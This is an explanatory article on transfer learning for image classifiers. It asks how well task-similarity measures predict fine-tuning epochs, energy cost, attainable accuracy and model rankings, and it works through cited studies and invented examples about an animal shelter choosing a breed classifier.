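# Task similarity as a predictor of the fine-tuning cost and final accuracy of pretrained image models

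## What is being predicted, and for what decision

Transfer learning is the practice of adapting a model trained for one task to another. It is the usual way to get a good image classifier from a modest number of labelled pictures, because trained models are free to download and training a new one from scratch takes far longer. Adaptation does not always go well, and the outcome depends on the old task, the new task and the model itself. Trying every available model would show which one adapts best, but few people want to do that much training. Researchers have therefore looked for a number they can compute before any serious training and use to predict how long adaptation will take or how accurate the adapted model will be. Many of these numbers measure how similar the two tasks are.

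Suppose an animal shelter has 3,680 photographs of cats and dogs, each labelled with one of 37 breeds, the same counts as in the training set of Oxford-IIIT Pets, a public benchmark. The shelter wants a program that names the breed in a new photograph, and a volunteer has downloaded four models that might work. One of them was trained to classify the images in ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand categories. A model's *source task* is the dataset and labels it was first trained on. The *target task* here is the shelter's photographs and breeds.

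*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier as having two parts. Most of the network turns an image into a vector of numbers, its *features*; the widely used ResNet-50 network produces 2,048 of them. A final output layer, or head, turns the features into a probability for each category. The ImageNet head has 1,000 outputs and the shelter needs 37, so the volunteer has to replace it in any case. The training options differ in how they treat the rest of the network. *Head retraining* keeps it fixed and trains only the new head. *Fine-tuning* also trains all or most of the pretrained weights. *Training from scratch* keeps the network's design but starts from random weights, so nothing learned on the source task carries over.

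*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared fine-tuning, retraining only the head, and training from scratch, using 16 networks on 12 datasets. Fine-tuning beat head retraining in 179 of the 192 network-dataset combinations and beat training from scratch in 189. With only 47 to 800 images in total, head retraining did at least as well as fine-tuning.

Training time is measured in steps or epochs. A *step* is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of images, and an *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. With batches of 256, one epoch of the shelter's photographs takes about 14 steps. The unit matters when comparing training times. Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned for 20,000 steps, which is roughly 1,390 epochs of Pets but only 68 of Food-101, a set of 75,750 pictures of food.

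### Cost, accuracy and order

The volunteer might want to know three things in advance:

- how many epochs of fine-tuning a given model needs before its test accuracy first reaches some fixed level, say 90% (*epochs to target*);
- the best test accuracy the model will reach within the time available (*attainable accuracy*);
- which of the four models will end up best, which second, and so on (the *order* of the candidates).

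It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and they come apart in practice. Stanford Cars is a set of 8,144 training photographs in 196 classes by make, model and year. With a network called Inception v4, Kornblith and colleagues got 92.7% accuracy on it from scratch and 93.3% by fine-tuning ImageNet weights. On a set of aircraft types the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. Judged by accuracy, pretraining hardly mattered on either. Judged by cost it mattered a great deal. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning came close to its best accuracy after 26 epochs, and training from scratch needed 444. ("Close" here means 90% of the best odds of a correct answer.)

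*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) also reports that on COCO, a dataset for locating objects in photographs, pretraining sped up convergence but did not necessarily raise final accuracy unless the training set had fewer than about 10,000 images. A similarity measure could therefore predict the number of training epochs needed well and final accuracy badly, or the reverse, so each kind of prediction needs its own evidence.

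A score that only ranks models has to do less than one that predicts their final accuracy or fine-tuning cost. It can be in any units, as long as it goes up when accuracy goes up. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) require that model *m* score at least as high as model *n* if and only if, after fine-tuning, *m* gives the correct labels at least as high a probability on average as *n* does. Scores such as LEEP and LogME are meant only to rank models in this way, while RESQUE is meant to predict the cost of retraining.

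The prediction the volunteer needs depends on her decision. To decide whether to reuse a particular model, she needs its attainable accuracy and its fine-tuning cost in real units, so that she can compare them with the shelter's requirements and budget. If she has already decided to reuse a model and only wants to know whether to pick a different one, a ranking is enough. To decide whether to train from scratch, she also needs a forecast for scratch training. A ranking of pretrained models doesn't include that forecast, and even the top-ranked model may be bad.

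That last risk is called *negative transfer*, where reusing a source model leaves the result worse than it would have been without it. Soni, Ju and colleagues (2025) cite it in *BeST* as a reason to choose the source carefully. They present their ranking score as a step before training and don't suggest that it could replace training.

With four candidates, the volunteer could fine-tune all four. Prediction becomes more useful as the number of models grows. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, calls training every candidate computationally prohibitive. *ModelLens* (2026) says that with tens of thousands of models available, even running the target images once through each is infeasible.

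### Similarity and transferability

*Task similarity* can be assessed from the images, the labels or the features that are useful for both tasks, and the answers may differ. ImageNet contains 12,455 photographs of cars, more than the Stanford Cars training set, but it sorts them into ten broad classes, while Stanford Cars has 196. The two tasks therefore have similar images but different labels. The Pets labels are closer to ImageNet's, since most of the Pets breeds are also ImageNet classes.

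*Transferability* concerns what happens when a particular model moves from one task to another. Soni and colleagues define it as the model's test accuracy after transfer, and say it depends on the source model, the layers added on top, the target data, and the optimiser and training method. The field uses these terms loosely. Soni and colleagues call their score a "task-similarity metric", and Ding and colleagues treat "task transferability" as another name for task similarity, while keeping the transferability of *models* separate. Whatever the labels, distinguishing task similarity from a model's transferability is useful for two reasons.

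Transfer between two tasks depends on direction, but many similarity measures give the same value both ways. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, measured how far a network's weights move during fine-tuning before accuracy on the target task reaches 95% of its final value. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that networks learn easily, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The distance was 554.2 from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and 20.6 from CIFAR-10 to MNIST. The symmetric version of the Task2Vec distance is 0.149 in both directions for this pair, so it does not capture the roughly 27-fold difference.

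*Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, 2018) reports the same pattern in fine-tuning times between several datasets. Going from a complex task to a related simple one, such as CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) to CIFAR-10, was generally easier than going from a simple task to a complex one, such as MNIST to CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning did not converge for some pairs.

Part of this gap has little to do with transfer, however. MNIST is easy from any starting point, random weights included, so getting there is cheap whatever the source. A fairer test compares two starting points for the *same* target. The Task2Vec authors define such a quantity:

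$$D(a \to b) = \frac{e_{ab}}{e_b} - 1$$

Here $e_b$ is the final test error on task *b* when training starts from a fixed initialisation, and $e_{ab}$ is the error on *b* when training starts from a solution to task *a*. Both are averaged over training runs. If the shelter's error is 10% from the fixed start and 8% from one of the downloaded models, the value is −0.2, meaning a fifth fewer errors. A positive value means negative transfer.

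The direction of transfer still affects the gains. *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets* (2021) describes different gains in generalisation for hard-to-easy and easy-to-hard transfer. Achille and colleagues conclude in *Task2Vec* that their symmetric distance is "ill-suited" to choosing a model. They note that pretraining on a large and varied task such as ImageNet often beats starting from a closer task of ordinary complexity. For the shelter, a model trained on a small collection of cat pictures could easily be a worse choice than one trained on ImageNet, even though its task seems closer.

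The other reason is that transfer depends on the model. Gao and Chaudhari made five small tasks from CIFAR-100 and measured the fine-tuning distances between them with two different networks. The two sets of distances had a correlation of only 0.21, on a scale where each set compared with itself scored less than 0.4, and even this weak agreement could be chance (p = 0.20). The result is suggestive at best, because there were only five tasks and fine-tuning is a fragile way to measure distance.

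*Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes each task by how much each block of a model trained on paired images and text contributes to the model's output on a few unlabelled images. The resulting task similarities were largely consistent within an architectural family but much less so between families. In the five models checked, the correlation between task similarity and actual differences in accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.13.

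Fine-tuning can fail even when two tasks are similar by any ordinary standard. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019) cites a case in which both tasks use the same images and labels, but one set of images is slightly blurred. A network trained first on the blurred set can fail to learn the sharp one afterwards.

### What a correlation measures

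Researchers usually judge a score by correlation: they compute it for several models, fine-tune all of them, and compare the scores with the resulting accuracies. Four coefficients are common, and they can disagree badly. Suppose the volunteer's four models end up with the accuracies below, and that she had computed two different scores for each beforehand. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Score 1 | Score 2 |
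| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 94% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 92% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 91% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 83% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Score 1 swaps the two best models. Score 2 swaps the two worst.

*Pearson's* coefficient measures how close the points in a plot of score against accuracy lie to a straight line. It uses the actual values, so one extreme model can dominate it. *Spearman's* is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks (first, second, third, fourth) instead of values. Each score ranks two models one place off, so both scores have a Spearman coefficient of 0.80.

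Kendall's coefficient is calculated from pairs of models. Four models make six pairs, and each score orders five correctly and one wrongly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 for each score.

*Weighted Kendall* gives more weight to pairs of models near the top of the ranking. The weight of a pair is usually 1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1), where r and s are the two models' ranks by true accuracy, counting from zero. The pair A–B therefore has weight 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and C–D has weight 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58. The coefficient is the weight of the correctly ordered pairs minus the weight of the misordered pairs, divided by the total weight of all six pairs, 6.25. Score 1 reverses A and B, so its coefficient is (4.75 − 1.5)/6.25 = 0.52. Score 2 reverses C and D, so its coefficient is (5.67 − 0.58)/6.25 = 0.81.

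(Anyone implementing this should divide by the total weight, as Ding and colleagues do. The formula that Singh and colleagues print divides by the number of pairs, and with the eleven models of their benchmark even a perfect ordering would then score only 0.55. Their reported values go up to 0.99, so the slip is presumably in the formula and not in the results.)

| | Score 1 | Score 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
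| Pearson | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy of the top-scoring model | 92% | 94% |

Score 2 leads the volunteer to the right model, even though Pearson's coefficient makes it look nearly useless and Score 1 look excellent. Model D causes most of this mismatch. Without Model D, the coefficient for Score 1 falls from 0.93 to 0.33.

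Real results show similar gaps. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, LogME has a Pearson correlation of 0.627 and a Kendall correlation of 0.833 with accuracy.

A score's *regret* is the accuracy of the best model minus that of the model the volunteer picks by following the score. For Score 1 that is two percentage points. A score with a mediocre correlation can still have a tiny regret when the leading models are nearly tied. *LEAD* (2025) lists a weighted Kendall correlation of only 0.523 for a score called SFDA on the Caltech object dataset, but SFDA's first choice reached 99.5% of the best available accuracy.

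For anyone who wants a forecast in epochs or accuracy points, the bigger risk is that a formula can correlate perfectly with the outcome and still be far off, because correlation ignores units. Suppose three models need 10, 20 and 40 epochs, and a formula predicts 30, 60 and 120. All four coefficients equal 1, but the predictions are off by 47 epochs on average. A few past fine-tuning runs are enough to correct a constant-factor error like this one.

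The accuracy difference that goes with a given score difference often varies. Singh and colleagues found that on Pets, the shelter's own kind of data, two models whose LogME scores differed by 0.09 could differ in accuracy by 0.5 points or by 2.5. If the higher-scoring model is also slower to run, the volunteer cannot tell from the scores whether it is worth the extra running time. She needs an accuracy forecast in percentage points, along with its average error on models and datasets not used to fit it.

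## Choosing a target accuracy and measuring the cost of reaching it

Before the volunteer can forecast how many epochs a model will need, she has to decide what counts as finished. Accuracy can creep up by fractions of a point for hundreds of epochs, so "until it stops improving" gives a number that depends mostly on her patience. Researchers usually fix one of these end points instead:

- a test accuracy, such as 90%;
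- a fraction of the best result the model reaches, such as the 95% of final accuracy that Gao and Chaudhari used;
- a level of *training loss*, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct labels on the training images.

A fixed test accuracy suits the shelter, which can decide whether one wrong breed in ten is acceptable, but it works less well for comparing datasets. In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020), Li, Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned one ImageNet model on seven datasets with eight settings each. Every run on Oxford Flowers ended above 90% accuracy. No run on MIT Indoor, a set of photographs of rooms, got past 80%, so "epochs to 90%" can't be measured there.

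A target set as a fraction of the model's own best accuracy can be used on every dataset, but it gives weak models low targets. A model whose best accuracy is 70% reaches 95% of that at 66.5%, perhaps after three epochs, and is still no use to the shelter. How far the target falls below the best accuracy also depends on the formula. Kornblith and colleagues used 90% of the best odds, where odds are correct answers divided by wrong ones. If the best accuracy is 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and 90% of that is 17.1 to 1, or 94.5% accuracy. If the best is 80%, the same rule puts the target at 78.3%.

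Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, chose training loss, and define training time as the number of steps until the loss falls below a threshold. This is easier to predict than test accuracy because it concerns only images the model trains on. For the same reason it can mislead. In one experiment in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, with only 1,000 training images from COCO, a randomly initialised detector eventually matched the pretrained one's training loss. On new images it scored 3.5 against 9.9. (The scale is average precision, or AP, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places.)

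The level of the cutoff matters as much as its kind. Suppose two of the volunteer's models learn like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Epochs to 80% | Epochs to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 40 |
| B | 6 | 20 |

Model A needs half as much fine-tuning as model B to reach 80% accuracy, but twice as much to reach 90%. A prediction, based on task similarity, that A needs less fine-tuning would be right at 80% and wrong at 90%, even though the similarity score and the training runs are the same. The volunteer should therefore choose the target accuracy based on what the shelter needs, before she looks at any training curves.

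She also needs a rule for models that never reach the cutoff. If A levels off at 91% and the cutoff is 92%, A has no epoch count. Leaving such runs out understates how long fine-tuning takes and removes the failures she wanted to predict. It is better to record them as "more than 100 epochs" and rank those models last.

The number of epochs needed to reach a high cutoff is also noisy. Oxford-IIIT Pets has 3,369 test photographs, so the random choice of test photographs moves a 90% accuracy by about half a point either way. Between 80% and 90%, model A gains about a quarter of a point per epoch, so a half-point shift changes the epoch count by about two on average, and by more near 90%, where the curve flattens.

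### From epochs to hours and energy

Converting epochs into other units takes only a few multiplications:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{steps per epoch}}{3600 \times \text{steps per second}}$$

$$\text{kWh} = \text{hours} \times \text{average power in kW}$$

*TerraNova* (2026), which describes a model of geographic data and not an image classifier, gives all the quantities for one run. Training lasted 128 epochs, or 4.23 million steps, at 3.6 steps per second on a single H100 graphics processor (GPU), which comes to 327 hours. The run used 128 kWh, an average of about 0.39 kW. Each epoch took about two and a half hours and used about 1 kWh.

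The shelter's runs would be far smaller. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 used 0.394 kWh per epoch on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, using an A100 GPU. At the same energy per image, one epoch of the shelter's 3,680 photographs would take about 1.1 watt-hours. The 26 epochs that Kornblith and colleagues needed on average for fine-tuning would use about 30 watt-hours, and the 444 they needed for training from scratch would use about half a kilowatt-hour. The electricity for either would cost little, so a cost forecast becomes worthwhile only when there are hundreds of candidates or when each one needs many trial runs.

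When the GPU, network, dataset and batch size stay the same, each epoch takes about the same time and energy. Total time and energy are then roughly proportional to the number of epochs, so a score that has a correlation of 0.9 with epochs has a correlation of about 0.9 with the other two as well. *RESQUE* (Sangarya and Kim, 2024) reports that its score correlates strongly with various measures of retraining cost. *Representation Shift Quantifying Estimator for Estimating Retraining Cost to Distribution Shifts* (Sangarya, 2024) lists these as epochs, gradient norms, changes in the size of the weights, energy and carbon emissions. On fixed hardware and data, the correlations with energy and carbon add almost nothing to the correlation with epochs, but gradient norms and weight changes are separate measurements.

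Geißler, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Training*, measured how much the energy per epoch varies. They trained classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to recognise facial attributes, identities, or both at once. On an H100, the average energy per epoch was between 47 and 49 milliwatt-hours for all three tasks. Training took an average of 358 epochs for attributes, 170 for identities and 85 for both, so nearly all of the difference in total energy came from the number of epochs. On an RTX 3090, a cheaper GPU, the epoch counts were similar but each epoch used about 81 milliwatt-hours.

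The number of epochs is a poor measure of the energy used in training when runs differ in other ways. A larger network uses more energy per image. Keeping the pretrained part fixed also saves energy. Geißler and colleagues found that it cut average energy use by 24% to 45%, depending on the GPU, in a test on data from wearable sensors. Ten epochs of head retraining therefore use less energy than ten epochs of fine-tuning the same network.

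### How the training settings change the count

The same model on the same photographs can need very different numbers of epochs depending on its *hyperparameters*, the settings someone chooses before training. The most important is the *learning rate*, which sets how far each step moves the weights. *Momentum* adds a fraction *m* of the previous update to each new one. If the direction stays the same, the updates build up to 1 + *m* + *m*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *m*) times their original size. This gives the *effective learning rate*:

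$$\eta' = \frac{\eta}{1-m}$$

Here $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate. A common default is a learning rate of 0.01 with momentum 0.9, which gives an effective rate of 0.1. Zancato and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on the MIT Indoor dataset with several combinations of learning rate and momentum, and got similar loss curves whenever the effective rate was the same. In their approximation, which holds for small rates, halving the effective rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given loss.

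Batch size determines how many steps are in an epoch. In the same approximation, it affects only the noise in the updates, so the number of steps needed to reach the target stays roughly constant. If the shelter's model needs 200 steps, that is 14 epochs with batches of 256 and three and a half with batches of 64. People often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which closes some of this gap, but an epoch count is still hard to interpret without the batch size.

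Geißler and colleagues tried 16 combinations of batch size, from 64 to 4,096, and learning rate, from 0.0001 to 0.1. The worst combination typically used more than five times the energy of the best. Batch size mainly changed the energy used per epoch, while the learning rate changed the number of epochs. Training did not converge properly at a learning rate of 0.1 and was slow at 0.0001. They found no general rule for choosing the best combination, and the best batch size was small for the faces but larger for the sensor data.

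Many training recipes also cut the learning rate partway through, and accuracy often jumps when they do. Li and colleagues cut it tenfold at epochs 150 and 250 of 300. If a model trained this way first passes 90% accuracy just after epoch 150, the number of epochs it needed depends mostly on when the rate was cut. Moving that cut to epoch 60 might reduce the number to about 60, with the same source and target.

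*Early stopping* ends a run when accuracy or loss on held-out images hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, so it adds epochs after the best result. Geißler and colleagues used a patience of 40. If they used the term in its usual sense, a run that stopped at epoch 85 had its best result around epoch 45, and the remaining epochs brought no improvement. A short patience adds fewer epochs but can end a run on a plateau just before a cut in the learning rate would have raised accuracy.

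### The best learning rate depends on similarity

All of this would matter less if one sensible setting suited every pair of tasks. Li and colleagues found that it doesn't. They spent more than 10,000 GPU-hours searching for good settings, mainly with a network called ResNet-101. These are the effective learning rates that gave the lowest error when they fine-tuned from ImageNet, next to a similarity score that they computed from image features:

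| Target dataset | Similarity to ImageNet | Best effective learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 0.892 | 0.005 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.862 | 0.001 |
| CUB Birds | 0.860 | 0.05 |
| MIT Indoor | 0.856 | 0.01 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.845 | 0.5 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.844 | 0.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 0.840 | 1.0 |

Targets more similar to the pretraining data did better with smaller learning rates, and the best rates differ by a factor of a thousand. Spearman's coefficient between similarity and best rate is −0.89. The correlation is weaker for models pretrained on iNaturalist (plants and animals) or Places365 (scenes), at −0.59 and −0.66, and seven datasets is a small sample. When models were trained from scratch, the best rate was much larger and nearly the same for every target. Li and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already sits near a good solution for a similar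 task, so large steps overshoot it. A randomly initialized model starts about equally far from a good solution for any task, which would explain why its best rate hardly varies.

A comparison that uses one fixed setting therefore favors some pairs over others. The error on Dogs was 17.2% with the common default, but 10.1% with no momentum, half the learning rate and no weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero). The same change raised the error on Cars from 9.1% to 13.1%. Anyone who used only the default would underestimate how well ImageNet transfers to Dogs.

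The choice of effective rate can change which source looks better. For the aircraft photographs, at an effective rate of 0.1, the iNaturalist model had an error of 19.9% and the Places365 model 21.3%. At 0.01, the Places365 model had the lower error, 25.3% compared with 27.2%.

Li and colleagues measured final error after training every fine-tuned model for 300 epochs, not the number of epochs needed to reach a target accuracy. Their finding still makes fine-tuning time harder to predict, because smaller learning rates take more steps to move the weights the same distance. When the target task is similar to the pretraining task, the weights have less far to move but seem to need smaller steps, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. If everyone tunes the learning rate for final accuracy, fine-tuning could be no faster on similar tasks than on dissimilar ones.

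The volunteer can fix one training recipe and accept that her forecast holds only for that recipe. Or she can tune each model separately and include the tuning runs in the total. Six learning rates and four weight decays make 24 runs, so at 20 epochs per run, each model takes 480 epochs. To reduce this computation, Li and colleagues propose searching thoroughly on a few reference datasets, finding the one whose similarity to the source is closest to the new dataset's, and searching only the range of learning rates that worked there.

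### Faster training without higher accuracy

Two other papers, from 2018 and 2019, also found the split between training time and final accuracy that Kornblith and colleagues saw on cars and aircraft. All three papers used networks that are now old, so their numbers are not reliable forecasts for a current model.

Kornblith and colleagues trained separate copies of Inception v4 for different numbers of steps, some from ImageNet weights and some from random ones, with tuned hyperparameters. Their 26 and 444 epochs are therefore the lengths of complete runs, not the points at which one long run reached the target accuracy. In steps, the averages were 1,151 for fine-tuning and 19,531 for training from scratch, a 17-fold difference. Results varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 12 to 58 epochs for fine-tuning and from 208 to 873 for training from scratch. Even a perfect forecast of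 the average would often be off by a factor of two for a particular dataset. On the aircraft photographs, training from scratch matched fine-tuning with as few as 1,600 training images.

For *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár trained the same object detector on COCO's 118,000 training images for five lengths of time. The AP scores with a ResNet-50 network were:

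| Approximate epochs | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From ImageNet weights | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| From random weights | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |

Pretraining improves accuracy by 3.5 points at 24 epochs but gives no advantage at 72. The time it saves also depends on the target accuracy. The pretrained detector reaches 40 within 24 epochs, while the one without pretraining needs 48. Both need the longest run to reach 41, so pretraining saves no time at that target.

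With 10,000 images, the pretrained and random starts still reached about the same accuracy, 26.0 and 25.9, but the random start took 220,000 steps instead of 60,000. With 3,500 images, the random start reached only 9.3, against 16.0 for the pretrained one. The shelter has about 3,500 photographs, but COCO images contain about seven labelled objects each, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to the shelter.

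He and colleagues also point out that pretraining takes computation, typically 100 epochs over ImageNet. Including pretraining, the detector trained from scratch saw far fewer images than the pretrained one. The volunteer can ignore this because she downloads a finished model, but a company that has to pretrain its own model must count it.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, fine-tuned ImageNet models on images much less like ImageNet's, using about 250,000 photographs of retinas and 223,000 chest X-rays. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one. On the retinas, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC from 96.4% to 96.7% but made no difference for a network about a third of its size. On the X-rays, it raised AUC for some conditions and lowered it for others. With only 5,000 retina images, the gain for ResNet-50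 grew to 2.4 points, while two smaller networks gained 0.3 and 0.1. Pretrained models converged faster throughout.

Raghu and colleagues then tested why pretrained weights sped up training. For each layer, they drew random weights with the same average and spread as the pretrained ones, which keeps the scale of the weights but removes everything the model has learned about images. Training was still considerably faster than with ordinary random weights. With 10,000 retina images, the rescaled random weights also reached an AUC of 94.4%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary random weights and 94.8% for the pretrained ones. Most of the benefit here came from the scale of the weights. A measure of how similar retinas are to ImageNet photographs can't account for that part, so it can at best predict the rest. However, Raghu and colleagues used standard hyperparameters without tuning them for each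 case, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that tuning could have changed the gaps.

Later work supports the finding that pretraining speeds up training more firmly than the finding that it leaves final accuracy unchanged. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) repeated the COCO comparison with a newer type of network. Pretrained models needed about 100 epochs, compared with about 400 for randomly initialised ones. Training from scratch reached a final accuracy up to 1.4 AP higher than ordinary ImageNet pretraining, though peak AP varied with the pretraining method. In medicine, *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) summarises Raghu and colleagues as finding that pretraining improves accuracy little but makes models converge much faster.

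Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, found that fine-tuning was both faster and more accurate than training from scratch on birds, cars and CIFAR-10 with four networks. They argue that a fine-tuned model keeps only a small part of what it learned in pretraining, but that this part is very hard to learn from a small dataset. Their accuracy result differs from that of the earlier papers but need not contradict it. The bird and car sets have only about 6,000 and 8,000 training images, and the COCO results show that the gap depends heavily on how long the scratch model trains. Kornblith and colleagues trained a model from scratch to within 0.6 points of fine-tuning on the same cars, but with tuned settings and a training budget many times larger than fine-tuning needed.

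There is less evidence on how the amount of pretraining affects the number of epochs, and the most direct study used a language model. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights from 15 points in its pretraining, on four collections of text and the genome of a house cat. Each run stopped after three epochs without improvement. Models with more pretraining generally converged in fewer epochs, and the amount of fine-tuning data had no clear effect. The trend agrees with the image results, but the epoch counts mean little for photographs because each epoch was at most one step. The largest fine-tuning set had 1,100 tokens (pieces of text), which is less than one batch.

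## Measuring how far apart the source and target datasets are

The training times in the last section came from finished runs, but before training, the volunteer has only her own labelled photographs and, if she can get them, the images and labels used to train each model she downloaded. Several measures express the distance between two datasets as a single number. Most of them run both datasets through the same *reference network*, an already trained model that converts each image into features, because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

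The simplest measure, the *centroid distance*, averages the features of all the images in each dataset and takes the distance between the two averages. It takes little compute, but it ignores how the features vary within each dataset. A dataset of cats and lorries could have nearly the same average as a dataset of entirely different things.

### Earth mover's distance

Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, keep one average per class. They computed features with a ResNet-101 trained on JFT, a very large image dataset, and gave each class a weight equal to its share of the dataset's images. They then worked out the cheapest way to turn the source into the target, where moving a share of the images from one class to another costs that share times the distance between the two class averages. The lowest possible total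 is the *earth mover's distance*:

$$d(S,T) = \min_f \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \text{similarity} = e^{-0.01\, d(S,T)}$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the share moved from source class *i* to target class *j*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their averages. Suppose the source has wolves and lynxes, the target has dogs and cats, and the distances are these (the numbers are invented):

| | Dogs (50% of target) | Cats (50% of target) |
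| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolves (60% of source) | 10 | 20 |
| Lynxes (40% of source) | 22 | 12 |

The plan with the smallest total distance moves 0.5 of the weight from wolves to dogs, then moves the remaining 0.1 from wolves and all 0.4 from lynxes to cats. The total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 11.8, which gives a similarity of 0.889.

The exponential compresses the range of scores. Li and colleagues compared the best learning rates with similarities to ImageNet that ranged only from 0.840 to 0.892, but by this formula those two scores correspond to distances of 17.4 and 11.4.

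To test the measure, Cui and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network from scratch on ImageNet, on iNaturalist (665,000 photographs) and on both together. They also picked out the source classes closest to their targets, mainly the birds, dogs, cars and aircraft, and trained a network on just those 585 classes. Then they fine-tuned every network on seven datasets, with these accuracies (%):

| Target | ImageNet | iNaturalist | Both | 585 closest classes |
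| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUB Birds | 82.8 | 89.3 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| NABirds | 82.0 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 96.3 | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 84.2 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 91.3 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Aircraft | 85.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| Food-101 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.4 |

Accuracy generally rose with similarity. Food-101 was the exception, which Cui and colleagues attributed to its 750 training images per class, which leave little room for pretraining to improve accuracy. In the last two columns, the combined source did worse on most targets than the better of its two parts, despite its 6,089 classes, while the 585 selected classes beat ImageNet on five of the seven targets.

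The dog result matters most for the shelter. ImageNet, which has many dog breeds, beat iNaturalist by 5.7 points. But the two datasets also differ in size, number of classes and style of photograph, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from their distance from the target dataset.

### Separating distance from source size

Xiangyang Li, Luis Herranz and Shuqiang Jiang (2019), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Fine-Tuning in Deep Model for Visual Recognition*, controlled for size by giving every source 500 classes. They divided up ImageNet's thousand classes using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. One target was 100 dog breeds. Its far source contained only man-made things, while its near source had 18 other dog breeds, 333 other living things and 149 man-made things. The other target was 100 kinds of instrument, such as locks and fishing poles, with mostly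 man-made things as the near source and mostly living things as the far one. The accuracies after fine-tuning were:

| Target | Near source | Far source | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs | 59.6% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| Instruments | 67.1% | 61.6% | 54.2% |

After fine-tuning, the near source led by 3.6 points on dogs and 5.5 on instruments. When the researchers kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on them, it led by 16.1 and 12.5 points. Distance therefore seems to matter more when only the classifier is trained than in fine-tuning, which can partly make up for a poor match. The gap also narrowed as the number of target images per class rose from 30 to 1,200.

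These results call for caution because the network was a close copy of AlexNet, a 2012 design, and every run started from the same learning rate. Less similar tasks tend to need larger learning rates, so tuning the rate might have helped the source datasets far from the target.

In a separate experiment, Xiangyang Li and colleagues varied the number of source classes and chose them at random, which keeps the distance to the target roughly constant. Sources with 80, 200, 500 and 800 classes gave accuracies of 61.4%, 66.8%, 76.0% and 79.3%, compared with 62.5% from scratch. Going from 200 classes to 800 raised accuracy by 12.5 points, more than twice the near-far gap on either target. Fine-tuning also converged faster than training from scratch, especially when the source had many classes. The earth mover's distance does not account for these effects, because it uses each class's share of the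 images rather than the number of images. Cui and colleagues made this choice deliberately, arguing that extra images add little once a source is as large as ImageNet.

Bhattacharjee, Kender and colleagues (2019), in *P2L*, put size and distance into one score:

$$E = z(\log |s|) + k \cdot z(D)$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of source images and $D$ is the distance between the average feature vectors of the two datasets, computed with an ImageNet network called VGG16. The function $z$ subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that size and distance are on the same scale. The constant $k$ sets how much distance counts, and has to be negative for a distant source to lose points. The researchers tuned it on nine other tasks and then tried to pick the best of 17 sources for each of 14 image datasets:

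| Rule for choosing the source | Mean accuracy | Mean Spearman coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P2L score | 65.6% | 0.70 |
| Largest source | 61.4% | 0.69 |
| Closest source | 64.1% | 0.53 |

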